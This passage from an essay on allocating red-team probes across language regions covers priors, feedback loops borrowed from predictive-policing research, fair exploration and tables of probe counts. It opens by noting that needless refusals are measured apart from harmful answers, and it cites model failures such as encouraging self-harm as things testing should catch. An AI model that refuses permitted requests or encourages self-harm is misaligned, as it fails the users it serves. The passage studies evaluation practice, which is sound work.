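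This shows that a team should measure needless refusals separately from harmful answers, especially in a region where it is about to tighten the rules, though it doesn't show that over-testing causes those refusals.

### Police patrols and shared experiments

Research on predictive policing has examined a similar problem, in which earlier data determine where new data are collected. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one police officer and two areas, using an urn that contains balls of a different colour for each area. Each day, the officer goes to the area matching the colour of a randomly drawn ball. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

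If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits is random, and its distribution depends on the balls in the urn at the start, which act as a prior. Ensign and colleagues fix the model with a form of inverse-probability weighting, which gives a crime less weight the more likely the officer was to be sent to the area where it was found.

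The urn records crimes but not visits that find none. A Beta distribution counts passes as well as failures, so sending more probes to region D doesn't in itself raise D's estimated failure rate. The runaway effect would return if the team ranked regions by the number of failures found. The comparison also fits region B in one respect, because a wrong belief about a place can't be corrected if nobody visits it.

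Complaints from users could help, much as crime reports from residents do in the urn model, where they reduce the distortion but don't remove it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on Bogotá in which the predictions missed crime in districts where victims reported less of it. A developer that relies on complaints could similarly miss failures in B if its speakers rarely complain.

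Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive policing was on average less biased and more accurate than the traditional method of patrolling known hot spots, although its bias grew faster. In some cases, it tended to send too many officers to White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies. They also describe a field trial that found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did, though the trial didn't study long-term feedback. A red team should likewise compare an adaptive rule with what its testers would otherwise do, since people who choose prompts by hand may also neglect languages they don't speak.

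Other research examines who should bear the burden of trying uncertain options. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) gives an example with two groups that share one option. Each group also has a better option of its own, but someone has to try the shared one often enough to learn that it is worse. If the first group loses 0.1 points per trial and the second loses 0.4, the total loss is smallest when the first group does all the trials and the second learns from the results. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that, under some conditions, such a free rider's total loss stays bounded however long the process runs.

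In these examples, a poor prior harms the group that takes part in the trials. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) similarly warns that some subgroups of patients may receive more of the treatments that turn out to be worse. Red teaming before release mostly shifts the risk to the untested group, because nobody receives the test responses as real advice. Testing can still harm participants if a developer tests on live users, and it can also harm the people who do the testing. Azime and colleagues used machine-written prompts partly to limit how much harmful material their native-speaking reviewers had to see.

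### What it costs to protect region B

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum number of probes for every region. The table shows the effect of this with a budget of 1,000 probes. The second column gives the standard deviation of the team's belief about the aggregate failure rate if the prior for B was right, so it shows how much precision the team loses when the minimum wasn't needed. The last two columns show what the team would estimate for B if 20% of its probes there produced failures.

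| Probes in B | Standard deviation of the aggregate | Estimate for B, prior worth 100 | Estimate for B, prior worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no minimum) | 0.325 points | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.327 points | 4.2% | 13.7% |
| 50 | 0.330 points | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 0.342 points | 10.5% | 18.3% |
| 250 (equal split) | 0.486 points | 14.6% | 19.3% |

Requiring at least 50 probes per region widens the margin of error by less than 2%, which seems a very good trade-off. But this minimum only partly corrects the estimate if the team keeps the strong prior. Twenty probes with the weak prior give a better estimate than 100 with the strong one.

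The team should therefore also cap the weight of any prior it borrows from another region. With a cap of 10 observations, the rule would allocate about 49 of the 1,000 probes to B even if B's estimated failure rate stayed at 1%, and more once failures appeared. If the copied prior was right, the cap reduces precision about as much as the minimum of 50 does. Ji and colleagues also rely on weak priors to keep bias small.

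Reserving a tenth of the budget for random prompts from ordinary use would barely change where the probes go, because most of those prompts would fall in A, where the rule would put probes anyway. The 100 random probes would have a 70% chance of including a failure from B. But they would reveal little about smaller groups, since a language that makes up 0.1% of use would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in the sample. The team can avoid this by drawing the reserved probes separately within each region.

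A *worst-region criterion* is meant to protect the region that is worst off, for example by always probing the one with the widest margin of error. Here it would delay probing B even longer, because the prior gives B a standard deviation of only 1 percentage point, and the rule would send about 4,170 probes to C and D first. The criterion protects B only if the team ignores the priors when it calculates the margins. If the team assumes nothing about the failure rates, splitting the probes equally best limits the largest possible margin of error, but it widens the margin for the aggregate by about half.

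Publishing the priors requires no extra probes. A report could list each region's prior mean, the prior's weight in observations and its source, and the number of real probes the region received. It could also show how much the aggregate failure rate depends on the untested regions. With no data from B, and the other regions' rates taken as known, the aggregate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 8.0%. If 10 of 50 probes in B produced failures, a 95% interval for B's rate would run from 10% to 34%, narrowing the aggregate's range to between 2.6% and 4.0%.

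Outside evaluators could also set the priors, or at least the minimum numbers of probes. They don't gain from skipping a region, and they may know the languages better. In the joint government test, each institute reviewed the responses in one to three languages. But outsiders usually can't see the developer's traffic, and they could make a region look too dangerous by relying on old results. A rule that borrowed priors expire when a new model arrives would limit that risk. Huang and colleagues' system already gives no estimate when it has too few similar models to borrow from, and an outside evaluator could require the same when priors are borrowed across languages.

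### The case against equal shares

A developer could reply that splitting probes equally among regions treats people unequally. Under that split, B gets 15 times as many probes per request as A. The result also depends on how the team draws the regions. If it divided B into six regions by language, B's speakers would get two-thirds of all the probes while accounting for 6% of use.

An equal split can also leave serious failures undetected. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary requests leads to a severe failure, such as encouraging a user to self-harm. At a million requests a day, that is 900 severe failures a day in region A. The 250 probes that A gets under an equal split have a 22% chance of revealing at least one, compared with 57% for the 836 probes it gets under the aggregate rule.

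A team could account for this by multiplying each usage weight by the severity of failures in that region. Someone would have to judge severity in advance, and a mistake could leave a group untested, just as a poor prior can.

Requiring at least 50 probes in every region avoids most of this conflict. Region A would still get about 790, and the chance of revealing a severe failure there would fall only from 57% to 55%. But 50 probes in region B would have only a 5% chance of revealing an equally rare severe failure.
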